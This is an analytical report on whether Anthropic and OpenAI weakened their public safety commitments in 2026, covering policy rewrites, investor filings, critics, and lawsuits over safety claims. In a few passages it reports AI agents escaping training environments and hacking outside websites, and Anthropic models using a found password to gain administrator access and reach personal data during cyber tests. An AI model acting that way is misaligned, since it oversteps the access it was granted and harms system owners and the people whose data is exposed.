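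Anthropic considered keeping the structure of its old policy and defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Keeping the impressive wording while requiring little would have been closer to greenwashing.

In the policy itself, Anthropic put more weight on competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. Firstpost reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to the news site Business Insider.

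Karnofsky gave a somewhat different account. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and said it was meant to correct design flaws, not to respond to new dangers or recent politics. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, and he thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone. The company was therefore withdrawing a promise it expected to have trouble keeping.

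He also explained that one aim of the promises was to make it "embarrassing" for a company to miss a safety standard it had set itself, so that it would work hard to meet it. He believes this partly worked, because it pushed Anthropic to build much better defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons. But he was frustrated that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonourable, and wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected this.

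Neither the announcement nor Karnofsky's summary of his reasons mentions an incident. Both come from people who wanted the change, so they may leave out less flattering motives. They are still much fuller than any explanation OpenAI has offered for its tax form.

#### What happened to the practice

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compared the two versions and found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protection but had weakened its promises for future models, particularly on security.

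The rewrite dropped the threshold for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The rewrite ended that obligation, but Anthropic was already doing part of what it would have required. It was writing reports on whether its newest models might sabotage its work, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement.

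Anthropic announced changes to its policy but didn't explain everything it removed. Williams and Freund point out that the list of risks no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been keeping under review. They guess that the company no longer considered these likely to cause a catastrophe. In the introduction to the 2025 version, Anthropic also wrote that the policy helped it satisfy voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. It mentions neither in the new introduction, though leaving them out doesn't cancel the commitments.

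The rewrite also created new promises, some of them easy to check, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic says its safety goals are not "hard commitments", but it promises to grade its progress on them in public, and by April it had reported meeting two. That month it also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes to the policy, the power to request independent reviews of its risk reports. It had revised the policy four more times by July, according to the change log in the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One of these revisions stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which does not commit it to pausing.

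I would classify the rewrite as a withdrawal, but not yet a retreat. Whether it becomes one will depend on what Anthropic does when a model reaches one of the higher thresholds before the safeguards are ready. Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would now damage its reputation less. They are less worried than some critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. On balance, they prefer an honest change to a promise the company wouldn't have kept.

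They also report that some people now have less confidence in Anthropic's other promises. A developer in the worked example suffers the same kind of damage when critics notice a deletion. Anthropic openly accepted this loss of confidence, although it could have left the old text alone and relied on the escape clause later.

### More public warnings in 2026

Both companies talked more about the dangers of AI while they were weakening these documents. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) lists what Anthropic did in the first half of the year. On 27 January its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 19,000-word essay about AI as a "serious civilisational challenge". Exactly four weeks later, the company dropped its promise to pause. In the following months it withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown across the industry, and then released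 the model.

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the most advanced American models were dangerous. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, they called for regulation and for independent tests before developers release such models. They made the case in essays, on social media and at the United Nations. OpenAI also announced that it had paused training of its most advanced models, and its representatives said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

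Most of this was a warning about AI in general, but some of it was safety language. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that people want to know developers are building AI safely, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". She offered the pause as evidence. This was a claim about OpenAI's own conduct that critics could quote against the company after its next failure.

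Anthropic and OpenAI were also giving speeches about safety after incidents involving AI agents. In the preceding months, agents from leading labs had escaped from the closed environments where the companies were training them and hacked into outside websites. Others had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. If Anthropic and OpenAI had behaved like the companies that hid their sustainability awards, they would have been avoiding the subject of safety.

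The companies may have had other reasons to speak. Experts told the Associated Press that they seemed to want public favour and a say in the rules, shortly before the US midterm elections and the companies' expected stock market listings. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic engineer who had joined for its reputation for safety, had just publicly resigned and called for a pause in development. The companies treated his resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for years.

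Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential threats pushes aside present dangers, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. If she is right, a developer can talk about safety constantly and still say little about the failures that embarrass it, so the amount of safety talk is a poor guide to whether the company is avoiding comparisons with its own record.

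A clearer pattern is that both companies have moved from making promises about themselves to making proposals for everyone. Anthropic used to say what it would do if its safeguards weren't ready, and it now recommends what the whole industry should do. OpenAI pledged in its charter to stop competing, whereas Altman writes in his principles that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone". In September both companies asked governments to act. These proposals might do more good than one company's promise if governments adopt them, but a developer can't be accused of breaking a rule it has only recommended.

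OpenAI's training pause is an exception because the company acted alone. OpenAI also reported the pause after it had happened. A company can stop training once without giving outsiders any way to predict whether it will do so next time.

### Whether safety language has declined overall

These cases don't establish that safety language has softened across the industry. They come from two developers that were unusual in having made ambitious safety promises early. A developer can delete a promise to pause only if it made one, so anyone who searches for deletions will find them mostly at the companies that once said the most about safety, even if those companies still say more than their rivals.

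Eleven companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. In March 2026, Williams and Freund worried that some of them would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding the new reports and goals. They made this prediction within weeks of the change, and testing it would require comparing the old and new versions of all eleven frameworks.

There is little evidence of how the wording of product marketing has changed. Researchers can compare successive versions of a mission statement or policy, but each launch announcement is usually about a different model. If a developer calls one chatbot its safest yet and promotes the next one for its speed, it may have become warier of safety claims, or the new chatbot may just be faster. This gap in the evidence matters because a fear of looking hypocritical should affect advertisements more than founding documents.

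A systematic count across developers, like Bloomberg Green's count of sustainability terms in earnings calls, would help show how their wording has changed. It would need to cover the same kinds of document each year and include companies with both weak and strong reputations for safety. Counting only the word "safety" would miss the important change in Anthropic's new policy, which uses the word often but replaces "we will pause" with "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A word count would also mislead for OpenAI's 2024 tax form, which uses more safety words than the previous year's but drops them from the line that states OpenAI's purpose.

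Without such a count, a general decline is unproven. The evidence supports a narrower version of premise 4, that two leading developers withdrew specific statements about their own conduct while saying more about the dangers of AI in general.

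## Why the wording changed: fear of hypocrisy and its rivals

Fear of looking hypocritical is one possible reason OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew safety statements. Others are pressure for profit, competition, a political climate hostile to talk of AI safety, and legal liability. Each should produce a different pattern in which developers cut safety language, when they cut it, and what they cut.

### What each explanation predicts

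| Explanation | When the wording should change | What should go | Who should change most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of hypocrisy | After the developer's own safety incident, or shortly before it expects to break a promise | Claims and promises about its own conduct, even vague ones | Developers known for safety |
| Profit | Around funding rounds, restructurings and share sales | Promises that delay products or limit returns; slogans that attract customers stay | Developers courting new investors |
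| Competition | When rivals catch up | Promises to slow down alone; promises that depend on rivals stay | Leading developers with demanding promises |
| Political climate | After a change of government or an attack by officials | The word "safety" and calls for regulation | All developers that need the government's goodwill, at about the same time |
| Legal liability | After lawsuits or new laws | Precise claims that a court could find false; slogans stay | Developers facing lawsuits |

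Fear of hypocrisy has two versions. In the first, a developer has an incident and stops making claims that would remind people of it, as companies did with their sustainability awards. In the second, a developer realises it will soon break a promise and rewrites the promise first. Breaking a promise is a public failure of conduct, so it counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt.

Profit and competition are hard to tell apart as motives, because a developer that falls behind its rivals also loses revenue. But if all the rivals accepted the same limits, a developer that had worried only about being overtaken should be willing to slow down, while one that mainly wanted to earn more should still resist, because a slowdown would delay its sales.

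### How OpenAI's changes fit

The timing of OpenAI's tax form is weak evidence for any one explanation over the others. The form came soon after the company's restructuring, which fits the profit explanation, but also after families sued over harm to users, which fits both liability and fear of hypocrisy.

The wording is more informative. OpenAI cut "safely" from its mission but described its safety work at greater length elsewhere on the form. A company trying to avoid comparisons with its recent incidents would have had more reason to shorten that description than to cut "safely". A cautious lawyer would also have worried more about the description, because claims about particular committees and papers are easier to prove false than the word "safely". A company that thought the word "safety" was politically dangerous would have been unlikely to use it more often.

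The same edit removed the line about being "unconstrained" by financial return, which fits the profit explanation. OpenAI had just reorganised its for-profit business, which would have made the old line awkward to keep. Fear of hypocrisy could have played a part, but the embarrassing claim would have been the one about money. OpenAI may also simply have wanted the same mission sentence in all its documents.

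OpenAI's old pledge to stop competing with a careful rival is a better candidate for the second version of the hypocrisy explanation. The pledge was easy to make in 2018, when no such rival was close to building AGI. By 2026 Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for the lead and presenting itself as a safety company, so critics could plausibly have demanded that OpenAI honour the pledge. Leaving it out of the new principles made that demand a little easier to refuse. But competition alone would also be a reason to leave it out, and Altman's remark about updating the company's views is too general to show which explanation is right.

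### How Anthropic's change fits

Competition explains much of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The policy's new wording is consistent with this explanation, since it includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" and its remaining promises to delay depend on what rivals do. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better and it could adopt them at a similar cost.

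Anthropic's promise to delay when every competitor has strong safeguards doesn't establish whether competition or profit explains the change. In principle, a company that only wanted revenue would have no reason to make this promise, but Anthropic may never have to keep it, so such a company could have made it anyway. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, in the month it dropped the pledge. The timing doesn't show that investors asked for the change, and Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year.

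Investors could gain more influence over Anthropic after it sells shares to the public. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe. This pressure did not yet exist in February 2026, but executives planning a share sale might have anticipated it.

An equally striking coincidence supports the political explanation. In the month Anthropic rewrote its policy, President Trump announced that every federal agency had to give up Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. But Nolan reports that the dispute began because Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had rewritten its policy to please the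 government, it would presumably have given way on these uses, which the government cared about, rather than on a promise to pause training.

Politics may have had a less direct effect. Anthropic had hoped that its promises would become a model for regulation. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one defender of the original policy wrote that the case for such promises depended on their "translating into regulation", which had become extremely unlikely. On this account, Anthropic changed the wording because it had lost one of the main benefits it expected from a burdensome promise, not because it was afraid of the word "safety".

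Fear of legal liability could explain the change in wording, since Anthropic deleted a precise promise. But Anthropic had already written a separate, more limited framework to comply with California's law, so it had less legal reason to weaken the voluntary one.

The first version of the hypocrisy explanation works only if the rewrite followed a safety incident. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* mentions a possible one, in which someone had recently used Claude to steal Mexican government data. The rewrite removed cyberattacks from the risks that Anthropic was keeping under review, so both the timing and the subject match.

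However, in the old policy Anthropic said only that it was watching the risk of such misuse, not that Claude was safe against it. A theft of data doesn't make that statement hypocritical. Anthropic also didn't stop talking about hacking afterwards. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), it first had its Mythos-class models in February but kept them from general release until June, when stronger protections against cyber misuse were ready.

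The second version fits better. Competition explains why Anthropic didn't want to pause, but not why it changed the policy before it had to decide whether to pause. Williams and Freund describe three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. A company that didn't mind looking hypocritical might have preferred the second option, because it would have kept the goodwill from the promise for another year or two.

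Anthropic chose the third option. It may have feared being caught breaking its word, or it may have thought it wrong to leave in place a promise it no longer meant to keep. Either motive would produce the same edit, so fear of hypocrisy is a plausible second cause of the change in wording, in addition to the competition that led to the change of plan.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 is the most formal evidence of how a developer expects its safety positions to harm it. Anthropic warned that its public statements on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc reports that it also warned of enforcement that similar rivals might not face, and of worse treatment in visa decisions for its staff.

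Officials object to the position itself, even when no incident contradicts it, so this is a penalty for speaking rather than for hypocrisy. The penalty might even be higher for a sincere company, since an insincere one could drop the position.

The Pentagon dispute is an example of a reputational risk that doesn't depend on Anthropic having broken a promise. The government acted against Anthropic because the company stuck to its limits on how customers could use its models. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found the government's actions retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation. Anthropic told investors that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended.

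Political losses can make silence rational even for a developer that doesn't fear being called hypocritical. In the earlier example, a developer that had never made a safety claim should stay silent when the risk of an incident was above 14%. If speaking also brought a guaranteed political loss of 9, that threshold would fall to 5%. With a political loss above 14, silence would be better even if the hypocrisy penalty were zero. An outsider who saw only the silence could easily confuse fear of political loss with fear of being called hypocritical.

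Another warning to investors comes closer to premise 2. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Like the hypocrisy penalty, this harm would normally arise only after something went wrong. But these statements are warnings, which a family suing Anthropic could use to argue that the company knew about a danger. A developer that feared this would cut its warnings and keep its reassurances, whereas premise 4 is about developers that cut their reassurances.

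Anthropic also admitted that it might fail on safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes the company's warning that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" protections. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information.

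Premise 2 would have direct support if Anthropic's filing warned that the same failure would hurt it more than its rivals, because customers and staff expect it to be safer. The passages that reporters singled out are about catastrophe, politics and lawsuits. Even if the filing does include such a warning, it would be modest evidence, because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, knowing that shareholders may sue over one that the company left out. Anthropic used 69,800 words on risks, more than four times as many as Meta used in its own filing.

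#### Too alarming or not alarming enough

Readers disagreed about the tone of these warnings. Mills called them the "wildest IPO risk factors in history", and Nolan thought they were perhaps the wildest ever. But Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI safety, thought after a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

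The warnings can be extreme for a share sale but mild for Anthropic. Mills compared the prospectus with other companies' prospectuses, which don't usually mention the end of humanity. Mowshowitz was writing for people already familiar with Anthropic, which has issued more alarming warnings elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic played down its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". If he is right, this is understatement in the strict sense, and closer to greenhushing than any of the deletions. But Anthropic was addressing investors, who might see spending on safety as a waste of their money. In that respect it is more like the deregulated utilities that understated their emission cuts than like the companies that hid their awards from activists.

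Anthropic's statements to critics in the same month support this reading. Five days before the filing became public, Amodei posted a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at Anthropic's expense. If Anthropic had feared being called hypocritical, it should have been most reserved with the people likely to make that charge, but it was more reserved with investors. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei wrote the post himself, while many lawyers review a prospectus.

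### A company that keeps talking

If safety claims attract extra blame, Anthropic should attract more of it than other developers, and it does. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public declaration from November 2026 with more than 90 named signatories, accuses Anthropic of racing to build the technology it warns about. It says the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The introduction says Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

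The signatories include Nobel laureates, law professors and the heads of several groups that want to stop or slow AI development. They are punishing Anthropic for the contrast between its words and its deeds, much as premise 1 predicts. But some of them may have other objections. One signatory, Guillaume Verdon, is well known for arguing that AI should develop faster, and the statement also attacks Anthropic for "self-serving regulation". The public rebuke also doesn't show that Anthropic has lost sales, staff or share value.

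"Quietly" is not a fair description of the February 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained on the same day. It describes some earlier changes more fairly. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, reports the complaint that Anthropic weakened its policy over several versions without forthrightly acknowledging it in public. Anthropic did record those changes in the policy's change log, but few people read change logs.

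Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, made a similar charge under his username in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He argues that a company which builds a dangerous technology on the grounds that it will be more careful than its rivals takes on a duty to do everything it can to change the situation. He objects that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares's criticism depends on Anthropic's earlier statements, because he judges the company by standards its own leaders have expressed.

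#### Amodei's reply to Calvin

Amodei had answered the same kind of charge in October. Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, had criticised Anthropic's response to a backlash over a draft AI bill that it had shared with Congress and that had then leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists Calvin's nine examples of Anthropic failing to live up to its image. They include:

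- huge deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research
- the dropped promise to pause, and the thinner framework written for California's law
- a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, blaming incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders on a "misconfiguration"
- the comment that "you can't do safety from second place"
- the draft bill itself, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

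Amodei replied on 21 October in a long post on X, which Mowshowitz reproduces. He wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society", and agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he took responsibility for the letter, the comment and the bill, but defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility. He considered the computing deals and the research spending ordinary business.

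He then listed what Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. It had supported California's safety law when this was "politically perilous", and had delayed its Mythos-class models, a delay he thought had probably lost it much of a several-month lead. According to Constantin, he said Anthropic's protections against biological weapons were so strict that rivals sometimes used them as a selling point against it. He also mentioned the clash with the Pentagon, Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

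Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. Even so, Amodei responded to a charge of hypocrisy by making more claims about safety, whereas we would expect fewer based on premise 2. His choice of evidence was also sensible, because most of his list consists of actions, and in the experiments a record of costly action protected a company better than talk did.

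#### More claims after the incidents

Anthropic kept making new public statements throughout the second half of 2026. In July it updated its web page on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. In September Amodei announced that outside evaluators would have lasting access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The cover of the prospectus still mentioned Anthropic's commitment to safety, during a fight with the government.

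In late October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that, beyond these evaluators, Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic partly slowed down on its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that, in a 30 November essay, Amodei said the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from the same month, includes a section on Anthropic's voluntary actions.

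The pause also complicates the competition and profit explanations, because it gives rivals time to catch up and delays revenue. But it doesn't refute them. Holding back a release is less drastic than halting training, and competition could still explain why Anthropic no longer wanted to promise a pause in advance.

The cybersecurity tests make Anthropic's behaviour more telling. Its models had broken into outsiders' systems, and it had one of the strongest reputations for safety in the industry. By analogy with the sustainability index, a company with both a safety incident and a strong reputation would be expected to go quiet. Anthropic did try to play down the incidents in its letter to Congress, but it kept advertising how careful it was.

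This has at least three possible explanations. Anthropic may not expect a large hypocrisy penalty, in which case premise 2 is false of it. It may expect one but think that the recruits, customers and political influence it gains by talking about safety outweigh it. Or it may have no good way to stop. A company on the sustainability index could leave an award out of its annual report and still describe its business, but Anthropic has built so much of its identity on safety that sudden silence would attract more attention than another claim. If the last explanation is right, we can infer little from Anthropic's example about developers that could stop mentioning safety without anyone noticing.

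On the whole, Anthropic also seems more cautious about making promises than about speaking publicly, as one would expect if it feared breaking its word. Amodei listed decisions the company had already made, and it reported the release pause after starting it. Critics can dispute a description of past conduct, but the company can't break it later as it could a promise. Permanent access for evaluators is an exception, because outsiders would notice if it ended.

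### What insiders say about broken promises

Karnofsky has come closest to saying this openly. He said he would have wanted a less ambitious first policy if he had foreseen the reaction to loosening it, which is direct evidence that criticism of broken promises can discourage a developer from making them. He had also intended the promises to make failure embarrassing, so at least one person with influence over the wording expected a penalty for falling short.

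His remark supports premise 2 better than premise 4. It is about what he would have promised in 2023 and doesn't explain why Anthropic deleted a promise in 2026. He expected the deletion to upset people and supported it anyway, so fear of criticism evidently wasn't the deciding factor. He was also defending an unpopular change, and it would suit him if critics were less harsh on companies that revise their promises.

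The comments on his post help explain the anger. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had told the commenter to hold Anthropic accountable to it. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. A defender of the change replied that there had been surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom. If employees did give such assurances in private, Anthropic was being criticized for a firmer promise than the one it had published, and more careful wording in the policy wouldn't have prevented that.

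Outsiders have made the opposite accusation, that the promises were never worth much. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She thinks the company always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to everyday harms. On her view, the rewrite made Anthropic look less hypocritical because its words now matched its conduct more closely. But she gave the company little credit for the change, and another developer might conclude that it is safer never to promise anything.

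### The comparison that would settle it

A convincing test would compare how developers change their wording after different kinds of bad news. Suppose a developer known for safety vouches for its own safety in 80% of its launch announcements, and that figure falls to 50% after a safety incident but only to 70% after a copyright lawsuit. The drop is 20 percentage points larger after the safety incident. Suppose a developer with a weak reputation for safety goes from 40% to 35% in both cases, so the difference is zero. If fear of hypocrisy explains the change, the difference should be larger for the developer known for safety, as it is here. A general dislike of publicity after bad news would reduce claims equally in both cases, and the effect of a change in the political climate wouldn't depend on when either developer had an incident.

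The comparison should also include safety incidents that nobody sued over, because lawyers might silence a developer after an incident that led to a lawsuit. The researcher would need to record the dates of funding rounds and rivals' releases, since either might lead a developer to cut a promise in the same month as an incident. The researcher would also need to measure the safety work itself, to tell whether a developer is doing less of it or only saying less about it. Promises need separate treatment from descriptions of past work, because Anthropic has cut back on promises while still offering plenty of descriptions.

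Because there are so few developers, internal records would be better evidence than statistics. For OpenAI's tax form, the useful records are the drafts and messages from the autumn of 2025. Fear of hypocrisy played a part if someone argued for cutting "safely" because the families' lawsuits made the word embarrassing, but not if the only comment was that the mission had to match the new company's legal documents.

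## What the law can do with safety wording

Premise 5 is that softer wording takes away something outsiders could have used to hold a developer to account. Their strongest use of it would be in court. But most kinds of lawsuit don't require the developer to have made a safety claim, which limits what a developer gains there by deleting one.

### One incident, with and without a safety claim

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot about self-harm, gets detailed advice and suffers serious injuries. Emails later show that managers cut the safety tests short to meet a launch date. In one version, the developer's website had told parents the chatbot was "safe for teenagers", and in the other, the developer had never said anything about safety.

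| Legal claim | What the person suing must show | After "safe for teenagers" | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless and this caused the harm | Possible | Possible |
| Defective design | The chatbot is a product with an unreasonably dangerous design | Possible | Possible |
| Failure to warn | The developer should have warned users about the danger | Possible | Possible |
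| Unfair business practice | The developer's conduct seriously harmed consumers | Possible | Possible |
| Deceptive business practice | A statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Possible | Only for what the developer left out |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The developer made a false statement and people relied on it | Possible | Gone |
| Misleading investors | The developer gave investors a false or misleading account of something important | Possible if investors relied on the claim | Mostly gone |

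A developer that says nothing about safety avoids the fraud claim and faces a narrower deception claim. The emails still show carelessness, whether or not the developer made safety statements.

A developer's safety claim can help the plaintiff even in a lawsuit that doesn't require one. Florida's attorney general, for example, argues that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Parents who had read "safe for teenagers" would expect a safer product, so the claim could support the argument that the design is defective.

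How much legal protection a developer gains by dropping safety wording also depends on whether courts treat chatbots as products, which is unsettled. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product. If courts accept that argument, injured users will lose the claims for defective design and failure to warn that depend on product liability. Claims based on what the developer said would then make up more of the remaining claims, so deleting the wording would protect the developer more.

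### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, which contains the phrase "Built with safety in mind", and disputes that phrase in its first sentence, "Not so", according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

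Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it gave dangerous answers, and that Altman pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. If OpenAI had never said ChatGPT was safe, one of the state's ten legal claims, fraudulent misrepresentation, would fail because it rests on statements such as "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The deceptive practices claim would be narrower. Florida could still complain about missing warnings, exaggerated abilities and a chatbot that talks as if it had feelings.

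The other eight claims would survive at least in part: negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, unfair practices, unconscionable practices, collecting children's data without parental consent, and public nuisance.

OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement in one document, but Florida's case still cites the mission. The attorney general's example of a deceptive assurance is an OpenAI web page that gives the current mission, without "safely", and then adds that safety is "core to our mission". Consumers are much more likely to see the website than the edited document.

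Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. If a court counted a million misled users as a million violations, the maximum would be $10 billion, though a court might count far fewer. The state also wants an order barring OpenAI from misrepresenting the risks.

In September, a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes his demand in a video: "Stop calling it safe. Stop pretending it's human. Stop selling it to kids." He wants the court to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

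If he wins his claim about the marketing, OpenAI will have to use less safety language. The public would lose nothing if the safety claims are false, just as it lost nothing when meat producers dropped misleading climate claims. But a court order against deception can reduce safety language just as a fear of hypocrisy can.

Uthmeier also used OpenAI's general warnings about AI. He argues in his motion that the defendants had publicly endorsed such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Anthropic described a similar risk in its prospectus, that its statements about danger could end up as evidence against it. If a developer deleted its reassurances but kept its warnings, opponents could still quote the warnings.

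The Federal Trade Commission Act, the federal counterpart of Florida's consumer law, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce this ban, so an injured user can't sue under it. The test for deception is similar to Florida's. The statement or omission must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices.

The FTC has already used this power against exaggerated safety claims about AI. In November 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools, of making false claims about how well they detected weapons. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC could check Evolv's claims against what the scanners missed. A claim that a chatbot is "safe for teenagers" is harder to check, but a regulator could still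 look at how often the chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice and what the developer knew about it.

### When "safe" is only puffery

Companies accused of deception often argue that their wording was puffery, meaning praise too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim. In the best-known example, Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." and won before a jury, but a federal appeals court reversed the result in 2000. The judges held that the slogan on its own was puffery, because nobody can measure whether one pizza is "better" than another.

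The court concluded that the slogan became misleading when Papa John's used it alongside advertisements that compared its sauce and dough with its competitors'. Those advertisements gave "better" a specific meaning. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the misleading message affected what customers bought.

On this reasoning, "safely benefits humanity" would probably be puffery if it appeared alone, because it gives no measure of safety and few people consult a developer's tax form when choosing a chatbot. "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is more definite because it names a group of users and suggests that protections are already switched on. A court could ask whether they are and whether they work. "Built with safety in mind" falls between the two. OpenAI could call it a statement of good intentions, while Florida could point to the parental controls on the same page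 and argue that parents would take the phrase as a fact about the product.

The puffery doctrine therefore gives companies a reason to prefer vague claims. A developer worried only about lawsuits would have reason to delete the specific sentence about teenagers and keep the vague one about humanity, but OpenAI did roughly the opposite on its tax form.

The same distinction matters when shareholders sue a company for misleading them about something important to the value of their shares. In most such cases, they have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. People who bought shares relying on a false statement in the company's registration documents usually don't have to prove this.

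Shareholders of the health insurer Cigna sued after regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business. The shareholders relied partly on Cigna's code of ethics, which stressed integrity and obeying the law. In 2019 a federal appeals court called this wording "a textbook example of puffery" and upheld the dismissal of the case.

Investors who sued Massey Energy, a coal company, did better. An explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010. Massey had told investors that safety came first, and had also published injury rates that the shareholders said were false. A federal judge refused to dismiss their case in 2012, and it ended in a $265 million settlement.

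Shareholders therefore lose little when an AI developer deletes "we put safety first" from its investor presentations. They lose more when it stops publishing the results of a particular safety test, because they could have proved a statement like that false. Investors who relied on a statement when they bought their shares can still sue over it after the company removes it.

### OpenAI's mission and the attorneys general

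Unlike an advertising claim, a nonprofit's mission can be enforced even if nobody has bought anything. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity's directors ignore its purpose. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In practice, a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has betrayed its mission has to persuade an attorney general to act.

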